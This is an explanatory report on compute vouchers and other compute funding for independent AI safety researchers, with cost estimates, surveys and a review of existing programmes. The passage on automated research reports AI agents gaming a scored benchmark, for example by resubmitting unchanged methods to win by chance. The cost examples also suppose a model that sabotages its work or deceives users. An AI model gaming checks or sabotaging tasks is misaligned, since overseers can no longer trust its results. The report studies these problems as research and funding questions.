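# Compute vouchers for independent AI safety research

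## What a compute voucher is

A compute voucher entitles its holder to computing time from any supplier on an approved list, paid for by a government body or a philanthropy. *From Vouchers to Visas* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025) reports that local governments in China, including those of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, issue AI start-ups vouchers typically worth $140,000 to $200,000. The US National Institutes of Health has piloted a related arrangement for biomedical researchers. Vouchers might also help people who study the dangers of AI systems from outside the companies that build them. Their experiments need time on expensive chips, and they compete for it with some of the richest companies in the world.

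### Compute and the GPU-hour

Compute is the processing capacity used to train, run or test an AI model. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for drawing images that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) treats compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Data and code cost almost nothing to copy, but someone has to pay for each hour of compute because a chip can do only so much work at a time.

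Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, and researchers measure computing use the same way. A GPU-hour is one chip rented for one hour. In the experiments for *LinMix* (2026), training a small language model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) took 233 GPU-hours, which is about fifteen hours on 16 chips.

The amount of computing in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. For this reason, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists hours on one AMD chip separately from hours on Nvidia's H100. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) assumes a price of $2 for an hour on the H100, while the cost estimate in *EngGPT2* (2026) assumes €2 an hour for a project that ran mostly on the older A100. It is therefore hard to tell how much computing a voucher for 1,000 GPU-hours provides unless the issuer names the chip, or how much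 a $2,000 voucher provides without a current price.

How much either can support depends on the work. Pre-training, which builds a model from raw text, uses by far the most compute. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models in full, needed about 1.05 million GPU-hours to pre-train the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, according to Morrison and colleagues. Fine-tuning (developers also say post-training) adjusts an existing model. The work specific to the chat version of Olmo 3 took 7,128 GPU-hours, under one per cent of the pre-training figure. The "reasoning" version, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, took 96,561. Most of that difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many long answers and software rewards the good ones.

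Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the full training run for their 32-billion-parameter model, which used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, cost $2.75 million. At the same hourly price, a Chinese-style voucher of $140,000 would buy 70,000 GPU-hours, enough for a fifteenth of the pre-training or nearly ten chat fine-tunes.

The estimate of ten is too high because it includes only the runs that worked. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 went to development (trial settings, failed runs, and comparisons between recipes). The share was above 91% in every post-training stage. At that ratio, the same $140,000 would not quite pay for one chat fine-tune and the experiments leading up to it. A researcher who uses a published recipe needs far fewer trials than the team that developed it, but a voucher sized for the final run alone will still be too small.

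Evaluation means testing a finished model by giving it questions or tasks and scoring its responses. It involves no training and can be very cheap. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 needed less than $100 of compute. They assumed 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each (a token is a fragment of a word), which came to $24 at $0.06 per thousand tokens. Longer answers cost more. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and 10,000 answers of that length would cost about $6,000 at the GPT-3 price.

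### Renting chips and buying access

A researcher can use a model in two ways. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its parameters, she rents chips to run it. She can then examine its internal workings, retrain it and keep the same version throughout the study. If the model is closed, it stays on its owner's servers and she sends text to it through an application programming interface (API). She pays by the amount of text processed and never sees the parameters.

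Many projects use both GPU time and API access. *OpenMHC* (2026), a study of AI models for data from wearable devices, used roughly 400 GPU-hours on academic clusters for its experiments, plus up to 1,000 more for fine-tuning. It also tested Google's Gemini through the API. Those tests would have cost about $3,400 at list price, but were free under a courtesy arrangement for researchers.

With API access, researchers don't have to do the engineering that large models require, which Anderljung and colleagues saw as a real advantage for academics and students. They also thought model owners could offer more than question-and-answer through an API, including fine-tuning and remote analysis of a model's inner workings. In 2022, they expected developers to become steadily less willing to let anyone download their best models. Open models have improved a good deal since then, and the Foresight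 Institute, a non-profit that funds research, claims in its call for proposals, *Local Compute*, that researchers no longer need to rely on closed ones.

That claim holds only for some questions. Researchers can use any sufficiently capable open model to study how a model comes to deceive its users during training. But to find out whether a particular company's product deceives its users, they need access to that product, which they have to buy from its owner.

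Chinese local governments issue compute vouchers for rented chip time and separate "model vouchers" for API access or a licence to a trained model. In July, the Beijing E-Town development zone opened a platform that deducts a model subsidy of up to 65% when a company calls a model. The zone says a computing-power voucher will follow (Beijing E-Town, 2026).

### Researchers outside the developers

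An independent safety researcher studies the risks of AI systems from outside the companies that develop them. The term covers professors, doctoral students, employees of non-profits and people working alone on small grants, but not employees of AI developers, even those who publish candid work.

The case for funding such people rests mostly on incentives. Companies test their own systems, but they have reasons to examine some problems more closely than others, and the Foresight Institute's call emphasizes questions that are on no developer's product roadmap. Companies can also discourage outside testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that developers implicitly threaten to ban researchers who demonstrate safety flaws, and that without independent research nobody knows whether the systems now in use are safe. Anderljung and colleagues add that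 people who forgo much higher salaries to stay in universities tend to care more about understanding a system than about making it perform, and are more likely to worry about the profit motive.

None of this shows that outsiders do better work. Anderljung and colleagues concede that companies have the advantage in salaries, data and infrastructure, and they hope academics will scrutinize models rather than build them. Subsidies also don't remove the threat that Klyman and colleagues describe, because the owner of a closed model can close a researcher's account even when a voucher pays for the tokens.

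### Credits, grants and allocations

Vouchers were a tool of public policy long before anyone applied them to compute. *Vouchers and the Provision of Public Services* (Steuerle, Ooms and colleagues, 2000) places them between cash and direct provision by the state. Its overview chapter, *Common Issues for Voucher Programs*, defines a voucher as limited purchasing power given to a person over a restricted range of goods. The money may go to the user or straight to the supplier, as long as the user has some choice of supplier.

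Bradford and Shaviro's *The Economics of Vouchers* lists four features of a voucher. The grant is tied to a particular consumer, the consumer has an intermediate amount of choice, suppliers may compete for her business, and the subsidy typically covers the full price up to a ceiling and nothing beyond it. The paper warns against treating these as a strict test, since programmes differ by degrees. Beijing E-Town's model voucher is still recognisably a voucher even though the buyer must pay at least 35% of the bill, but a researcher with no budget of her own could not use it.

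Three other kinds of support resemble a compute voucher. A provider credit is a prepaid balance that works only at the company that issued it. A cash grant is money the researcher may spend on chips or other permitted costs. An allocation is a share of time on a particular public or non-profit cluster, which the researcher gets by applying.

| | Who pays | Who chooses the provider | Unit of support | What happens to the unspent part |
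|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute voucher | A government body or philanthropy | The researcher, from an approved list | Money, GPU-hours or API use | The issuer's rules decide: it can stay with the issuer or pass to the researcher |
| Provider credit | Usually the provider itself | Nobody: the credit works at one company | Money, at that company's prices | The company's terms decide; it buys nothing elsewhere |
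| Cash grant | A government body or philanthropy | The researcher | Money | The grant agreement decides; the researcher may be able to move it to other costs |
| Allocation | The cluster's owner or its funders | Nobody: the time is on one cluster | Chip time or a period of access | It has no cash value, and access ends with the approved period unless the operator extends it |

The provider credit is the easiest of these to mistake for a voucher, because many people call both "credits". *Common Issues for Voucher Programs* mentions a food voucher that is good in only one cafeteria, the narrowest a voucher can be. A credit with a single cloud company is equally narrow. It pays for real work, but the researcher can't use it with a cheaper or more reliable supplier, so other suppliers have no reason to compete for her business.

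At the other end of the range, a voucher works like cash. Bradford and Shaviro state that a voucher is equivalent to cash whenever the recipient, given the same sum in cash, would have spent at least that much on the permitted goods anyway. Suppose a laboratory already spends $50,000 a year of unrestricted money on rented chips and receives a voucher for $20,000. It can use the voucher to pay $20,000 of its rental bill and spend the money it saves on a salary, as it could have done with cash. The restriction only affects recipients who would have bought less, such as a student who would have spent $15,000 of the $20,000 on compute and the rest on travel.

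Allocations differ from vouchers much as public housing differs from a rent subsidy. In the American programmes that Bradford and Shaviro describe, a tenant with a voucher searches the market, while a tenant in project-based housing takes the flat on offer and cannot move out without returning to the bottom of the waiting list. The cluster that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, runs for safety research resembles project-based housing. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes free time on 256 A100 chips and a team that supports users. Its *New Project Approval Form* requires project leaders to report on their research after the main machine-learning conference deadlines to keep their access, and to reapply when the approved period ends. Researchers who use the cluster give up the choice that a voucher would allow, but they receive technical help that a voucher alone would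 not supply.

The entry for vouchers in the last column of the table is vague because voucher schemes differ on who keeps any savings, as two related American housing schemes show. One fixed the subsidy in advance, so a tenant who found a cheaper flat kept the difference, while the other returned the saving to the government. An issuer of compute vouchers must also decide who keeps the saving, and that decision determines whether the researcher has any reason to look for a low price.

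### Where the proposal came from

The idea of subsidising outside researchers' compute grew out of plans for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American public body meant to narrow the gap between universities and companies. In 2022 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the NAIRR could either run its own clusters or give out credits for buying compute from other providers. They also recommended that researchers be free to spend their budget on using models through an API, even when another organisation hosts the model. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) repeated the proposal in its comments to the task force designing the NAIRR, and added that larger amounts of compute should come with additional review. A year later GovAI (2023) urged the British government to offer API access alongside chips, arguing that access to existing models might serve public scrutiny more directly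 than a national cluster would.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a credit that researchers could spend with several suppliers, which is very close to a voucher, though they never use that word. Their API recommendation would have widened the range of goods the credit could buy. They did not specify who would approve the suppliers, who would pay them, or what would happen when prices changed. They wrote for academics in general, with safety research as one of several uses.

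Sastry and colleagues tied the subsidy more closely to risk, suggesting that governments could steer compute towards technologies that reduce the dangers of AI, so that protective work arrives before the hazards it addresses. Recipients must have the skill to use the compute, they added, and subsidised projects still need oversight. They were less definite about what form the subsidy should take. They wrote that credits with the big cloud companies are quick to administer but can reinforce the power of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate the market outside China, while public provision avoids this but requires new institutions. They also noted that many economists prefer cash to support in kind. A voucher that works at both small and large suppliers would fall between those options, but they did not design one in that discussion.

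*Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, an undated forum post by safety researchers, proposed a different kind of support. It suggested a shared cluster, run independently of any university, for academics and independent researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. One reason was that small groups lose many hours to managing servers and to university procurement. A voucher would reduce this work only if the approved suppliers took it over.

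A harder problem, which Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, pointed out about the Chinese schemes, is that a voucher helps with cost but not with scarcity. His comments are reported in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*. More generally, Bradford and Shaviro note that when a voucher raises demand, its effect on prices depends on how readily suppliers can offer more. A voucher gives the researcher purchasing power, and its value depends on what she can buy with it, from whom and on what terms.

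## What independent safety research spends on compute

A safety study can cost less than $200 in compute or more than $200,000. The cost rises with model size, the number of versions the researcher trains, and the amount of text she has to buy from a developer. The budgets below use a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, as Ettinger and colleagues did for the H100 in 2025. Rental prices have risen during 2026, so the same studies would cost more today.

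### An interpretability study

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Suppose one of them rents chips to study what happens inside a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model when it deceives a user. She runs the model over a billion tokens of text, records the activity at ten of its layers, and trains a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that splits the activity into features a person can try to interpret one at a time. Real projects can be much smaller or larger.

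Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so the first step needs 2 × 32 billion × 1 billion, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. An A100 can do at most 310 trillion operations a second, so this would take at least 57 hours. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, timed the training of several small language models and found that untuned code took six times as long as such estimates. Multiplying by six gives 344 GPU-hours for the first step. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so with the same multiplier, an autoencoder with a billion parameters needs 32 GPU-hours and ten need 323. The total is 667 GPU-hours, or about $1,330.

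Failed and exploratory runs add to this. If they took up 82% of the GPU-hours, as they did for Olmo 3, the project would need 3,700 GPU-hours and cost $7,400. Four A100s running continuously would take 39 days.

Memory can be a harder limit than money. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That fits on an A100 with 80 gigabytes but not on the cheaper cards with 24 or 48 that many university groups own. Recording the model's activations takes even more space. At about 5,000 numbers per token per layer, a billion tokens at ten layers fill around 100 terabytes. A researcher can avoid storing the activations by running the model again whenever she needs them. If her voucher pays for GPU-hours but not disks, she has a reason to rerun the model even when that is wasteful.

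### A fine-tuning study

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with harmful requests. Each method had about 30 minutes on one H200, a newer chip than the H100, to retrain a model of roughly two to seven billion parameters. The agents produced around 150 scored methods for each kind of misbehaviour.

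At $2 an hour, 150 half-hour runs cost $150, and the whole set of ten costs $1,500. An H200 usually rents for more than an H100, and scoring the trained models takes extra GPU time. Idle chips also add to the bill. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and if each kept a chip reserved while it read papers and wrote code, the search would use up to 240 GPU-hours and cost up to $480 per misbehaviour.

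These runs are cheap because the models are small and the training is short. The chat fine-tune of Olmo 3 took about 14,000 times as much GPU time as one of these runs. Chen and colleagues also let 12 agents work for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, and another 12 on a 72-billion-parameter model. If every agent had a machine with eight GPUs, each group would use 12 × 8 × 168 = 16,128 GPU-hours in the week, or about $32,000. A student who can afford to test an idea on a small model may therefore be unable to find out whether it works on a large one.

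### An agent evaluation

In an agent evaluation, the model gets tools and a long task, and may write a lot of text before it finishes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test on unsolved mathematics problems in which the model gets four attempts per problem and can write up to a million tokens in each. By comparison, the GPT-3 bias study that Anderljung and colleagues priced at $24 used 400,000 tokens in total.

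Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published unusually full costs for a related test in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The test covers 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 of API use and 72 hours. Testing one model costs up to 68 × $300 = $20,400, so the five models in the first round could have cost up to $102,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

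Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems and used over $220,000 of compute, about eleven times the cost of its benchmark run. It solved one of the five in two out of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384, both above the $300 limit under the standard rules.

As in mathematics research, the cost of a safety test is the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts per task, the number of models and the spending per attempt. Safety researchers may need more attempts because they often look for rare behaviour. Suppose a model sabotages its work in 1% of runs. The chance of seeing no sabotage in *n* runs is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% after 299 runs. Those runs would cost about $1,500 at $5 each, or nearly $90,000 at $300 each. These figures cover only one task on one model and assume that the developer allows the test.

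### How evaluation costs have moved

The price of a given level of performance has fallen fast, but the price of testing the best model has risen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured both trends by combining token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs with archived API prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It estimated how the cost of a benchmark run changed over time among models with the same score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

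The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by 11.7 on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the estimated factor was 4.7, but the 90% confidence interval of 0.7 to 32 includes a rise in cost. The cost of running these tests on the top-scoring model at each date grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The two trends are compatible because newer models write much more before they answer. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold but a small gain in score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the total cost rises tenfold.

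The rise at the top is less certain because it comes from only five to seven models per benchmark. If it continued for one more year, a $20,000 evaluation would cost between $60,000 and $360,000. An evaluator can prevent this by capping spending per attempt, as Epoch AI does, but the score then shows only what a model can do for $300 per attempt. That may be enough for ranking models, but a criminal or government could spend more, and a capped safety test would miss anything the model can do only with a larger budget.

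A voucher denominated in dollars therefore buys more each year for a researcher who needs only last year's level of model performance, but less for one who has to test each new flagship model. Gundlach and colleagues note that even ordinary benchmark runs have not become cheaper on average, and that some SWE-bench runs now cost thousands of dollars, a strain on small academic groups that compare several models.

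Benchmarks also lose usable problems over time. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by late October 2026, about two months after Epoch AI compiled the list. Later models may have seen the answers in training, so comparisons that include those models will have to leave out the solved problems.

### The gap between universities and companies

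There is good evidence that universities have fallen behind companies in their ability to meet high compute costs. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams were building 81%.

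They also drew a random sample of 519 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and could infer the training compute for 109 models. Groups with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other groups. The association is strong, but money is only one of the causes they consider. Large clusters need specialist engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and academics often choose questions that need little compute.

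The share of large models that universities train is also an indirect measure for safety research, because most outside safety researchers study models that others have built. Besiroglu and colleagues saw academics moving toward studying existing models. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT, a language model that Google released openly in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics about the computing hardware they could use. They circulated the survey for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and 50 researchers from 35 institutions replied. About 60% were doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Some waited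 two or three days for GPUs, and 41% could not run one job across several machines, which rules out many experiments on large models.

The sample is small, and people who were short of compute had more reason to answer. The 85% figure may also simply reflect universities saving money by buying machines instead of giving students a cloud budget. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The figure does show that most of these researchers had no means of renting extra chips when the local cluster was full, which a voucher would provide.

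No newer survey seems to have replaced this one. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relies on its figures for four GPUs and the missing cloud budgets. It adds that access varies widely between universities. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of shared national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

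### Shortages of people and data

The largest survey on the question suggests the opposite. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, questioned American AI researchers in June and July 2022 for *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). It built a contact list of some 31,000 people from industry staff and researchers who had published at 20 leading journals and conferences. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, so fewer than 2% of the people on the list took part. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities.

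Ninety percent of respondents said that talent had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or programmers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive projects, although the question did not distinguish between old and new chips.

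In their 2023 CSET report on the survey, Musser and colleagues conclude that the researchers "are not primarily or exclusively constrained by compute access". That finding covers everyone in the sample. The report's separate statement about "most academics" is only that most of them did not name compute as a major factor that might make them leave for industry. The report and the later conference paper use the same survey, as CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* confirms, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

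The same responses contain evidence of a real shortage. About 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Heavy users worried most, and the heaviest academic users worried more than any other group. Gelles and colleagues warn that a general subsidy could widen the gap between heavy and light users, because heavy users would be the most eager to claim it.

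Part of the shortage is a lack of engineering skill, since someone who knows how to optimize training code can get more research out of the same chips. When Khandelwal and colleagues tuned the training code for a set of small models, it ran 4.3 times faster on average. On four A100s, the time to train a billion-parameter model fell from 41 days to 18.

### Safety researchers in 2026

Neither survey singled out safety researchers, and both are old for this field. The CSET sample included many specialists in computer vision and robotics, whose compute needs may be very different from those of someone testing a language model for deception. Its respondents answered months before ChatGPT appeared, when few people paid for long agent evaluations. The contact list probably left out people working alone on small grants who had no paper at a major conference.

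The 2024 sample did work closer to that of independent safety researchers. Between 70% and 80% of respondents used GPUs for jobs such as fine-tuning and running models, and 57% used them for model analysis. But every respondent was an academic, and most could at least queue for a university cluster, which researchers without a university post often can't do. The survey also covered chips and cloud budgets, which are weak evidence of whether someone can pay an API bill.

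The worked budgets better show where the surveys still apply. Four GPUs could finish the 75 GPU-hours of small-model fine-tuning in less than a day. For that study, CSET's finding that good ideas and the time to test them are scarcer than chips looks right. The interpretability study would take the same four GPUs a week if everything worked the first time, and more than a month with trials. Those GPUs would be no use for an agent evaluation of a closed model, which costs $20,000 per model, or ten times that with repeated attempts.

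Researchers also choose projects that fit the resources they have, which makes any survey of constraints hard to interpret. One CSET respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone like this can truthfully report that compute rarely stops their work, because they never started the projects that needed more of it. The same respondent thought there were several lifetimes' worth of projects that needed no extra resources, so they may have lost little by choosing this way. The loss is probably greater for safety research, because the questions that need a lot of compute include how the newest and largest systems behave.

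Compute therefore probably limits a minority of independent safety projects severely. It matters most for agent evaluations of new models and experiments on large open-weight models. Equal vouchers would give too much to researchers running small fine-tunes and too little to those testing flagship models.

### When agents do the research

Automated research could make compute scarce for the cheap projects as well. A human researcher has to think of a method, write the code, run it and study the result, so the chips often sit idle between runs. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 do all of these steps. For comparison, they paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose their own methods. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, at $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in API use.

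With GPU time at $2 an hour, testing a single idea costs roughly the following:

| | Idea from a researcher | Idea from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | Up to $1,200 (8 hours × $150) | Not counted |
| API use | Not counted | $6.40 (240 agent-hours × $4 ÷ 150 methods) |
| GPU time | $3 (three half-hour runs) | $1 (one half-hour run) |
| Share spent on compute | Under 1% | All of it |

At these rates, $10,000 pays for eight ideas from researchers, which take 12 GPU-hours in total to test, or about 1,350 ideas from agents, which take 675. The agents use more than fifty times as many GPU-hours because labour no longer limits the number of experiments. To support more experiments, a funder would now need more GPU time and a larger API account instead of another researcher.

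Whether this is worth paying for depends on the quality of the ideas. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven kinds of misbehaviour for which researchers submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results. But the test was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the best of 150 noisy results will look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

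Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier, more expensive experiment in which nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used $18,000 of tokens and model training, or $22 an hour. On the test models they recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, compared with 23% for two human researchers who spent seven days on the problem. But when Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

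Both experiments come from a company that sells access to the model doing the research, and both chose problems that software can score. Many safety questions have no such score, and even where one exists, some agents try to game it. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, including cases where agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better result by chance. Anthropic expects that the main bottleneck could move from proposing experiments to judging whether their results can be trusted. People would still have to do much of that judging, so a small group with plenty of compute could end up with more results than it can check.

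Automation also changes what a voucher has to cover. Five agents working for 48 hours on one kind of misbehaviour use up to $960 of API access and about $150 of GPU time. A voucher restricted to GPU-hours would cover less than a seventh of that total. If the issuer allows API spending, the voucher in effect pays for research labour as well as compute.

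## Credits and clusters open to safety researchers now

AI companies, non-profits and governments already give outside researchers free compute. The smallest grants are a few hundred dollars, and the largest British allocations have reached 150,000 GPU-hours. A voucher would help only where this support is too small or slow, excludes the applicant, or ties her to a supplier that doesn't suit her project. Several of these programmes had stopped taking applications by late 2026.

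### Credits from AI companies

OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 of API credits through its Researcher Access Program. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, staff review applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants then wait four to six weeks for their credits. Someone who applies just after a review may therefore wait more than four months. The credits work with any of OpenAI's publicly available models and expire after 12 months.

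Applicants need an active affiliation with a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research, so unaffiliated researchers do not qualify. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* adds that researchers who change institution can't transfer their credits and have to apply again. OpenAI's rate limits, which cap how fast a customer can send requests, still apply. This matters for evaluations with thousands of runs, but researchers can ask for a higher limit.

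The $1,000 in credits buys 200 runs of an agent evaluation at $5 a run, fewer than the 299 needed for a 95% chance of seeing sabotage that occurs in 1% of runs. At $300 a run, the credits cover only three runs. A researcher who needs more can apply again but has to wait for the next quarterly review.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI developer, offers much more to people who train models. In August 2026 it announced grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists topics including safeguards that survive later fine-tuning and the conditions under which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more widely.

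Applicants had until 25 September to send a one-page summary and their CVs. In *Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines Lab promised to review proposals within a week of the deadline and to support each project for up to six months. Under its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), credits arrive within 30 days after a successful applicant accepts and submits the paperwork, and they expire 12 months later. Adults could apply with or without an organisation. The main exclusions were the company's staff and their families, government employees outside universities, and people under American sanctions.

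At $2 per GPU-hour, $50,000 would buy 25,000 GPU-hours, though this comparison is rough because Tinker sets its own prices. That would be enough compute to run the ten small-model searches of Chen and colleagues more than thirty times. It would also be enough for one of their week-long searches on a larger model. Researchers can't use the credits to test another company's closed model through an API or to rent a server elsewhere.

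Thinking Machines' grant terms may put some researchers off. The company will not pay the overhead that many universities charge on grants, so researchers at those universities have to get the charge waived, find other money for it or withdraw. Researchers also need the company's written approval before they publish anything that uses its materials or mentions the company.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* describes research grants starting at $5,000 for students and scholars who train open-weight models, whether or not they work on safety.

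### Fellowships with compute attached

Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows Program pays for researchers as well as their experiments. Almeida (2026) reports in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* that each four-month place comes with a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month of compute. Over the four months, the compute comes to about $60,000 and the stipend to about $67,000. The compute budget would pay for the interpretability study in the previous section eight times, including the failed runs. The 2026 cohorts started in May and July.

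OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Applications closed on 3 May 2026. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, API credits and other compute support, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, which gives no amounts. They don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems. They can work remotely or from the Berkeley offices of Constellation, a non-profit that supports safety research. OpenAI requires references but no particular academic credentials.

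Both fellowships give compute only to members of a cohort, which has mentors from the company and fixed dates. This can suit someone who is free for four or five months and wants supervision, but it is a poor fit for a professor or non-profit employee who already has a salary and a research plan and only needs money for experiments.

### Grants that can pay for compute

The Alignment Project combined cash and compute on a larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million. OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million, and other new funders helped bring the total to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 of the applications. Grants ranged from £50,000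 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

University researchers, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. According to *How to apply*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AISI put together a package for each project, which could include cash for salaries and research costs, cloud credits, and help from expert researchers. At the launch, Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. AISI's *The Alignment Project* also mentions API credits.

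AISI pays its cash grants monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A small team that rents chips with grant money therefore has to cover the first bills itself, which it can avoid if it gets cloud credits instead.

Applications were open for six weeks, until 10 September 2025, and AISI aimed to decide by mid-November. When it announced the 60 awards, it said the next round would open in the summer of 2026. That round did not happen, and by August 2026 AISI had closed applications. It thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme during the year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

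The fund's backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments and several philanthropies, but also OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS. According to Business Today, OpenAI said its money would not influence selection. However, AISI's rules allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria.

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, offers rapid grants at the small end of the scale. It had made 77 grants worth just over $50,000 in total, or about $650 each, when it announced plans to expand the programme. Most paid for compute and API credits for people running evaluations, training small models or repeating earlier safety studies. The recipients were mainly BlueDot's own course participants and facilitators. BlueDot describes the application as lightweight and the decisions as fast, so a student who needs $300 this month is better served by these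 grants than by a programme that reviews applications quarterly.

### Time on shared clusters

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs the only cluster among these programmes that exists solely for safety research. Its 256 A100s are in Oracle's cloud, according to the center's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. Running continuously for a year, they would supply 2.2 million GPU-hours, about twice what pre-training Olmo 3 took. The cluster also has 870 terabytes of storage. Saving the activations for the interpretability study would fill more than a tenth of it.

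The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster is open to few new users. In September 2025, CAIS accepted new outside applicants only if they held a grant for AI safety research from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. According to an undated form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, the cluster is not taking applications and is primarily for professors because capacity is limited. Either rule excludes independent researchers without a Schmidt grant. CAIS also excludes projects that improve safety only by making models more capable in general.

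The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is far larger and serves all kinds of AI research. It consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel chips. The British government plans to spend another £1 billion to expand AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, government guidance updated in June 2026, lists two routes with no closing date. Gateway offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours to first-time users and to researchers who want to test their code before they ask for more. Rapid Access offers up to 20,000 to small and medium-sized British organisations developing AI products. A third route, for projects of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, closed in January 2026. The guidance gives no waiting times.

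A Gateway allocation is more than twice what the interpretability study needs, even allowing for failed runs. But Gateway and Rapid Access users have only three months to use their hours. To use all 10,000 in that time, a researcher has to run between four and five chips day and night. If she discovers after two months that her method doesn't work, she may have plenty of hours left but too little time to redesign the experiment.

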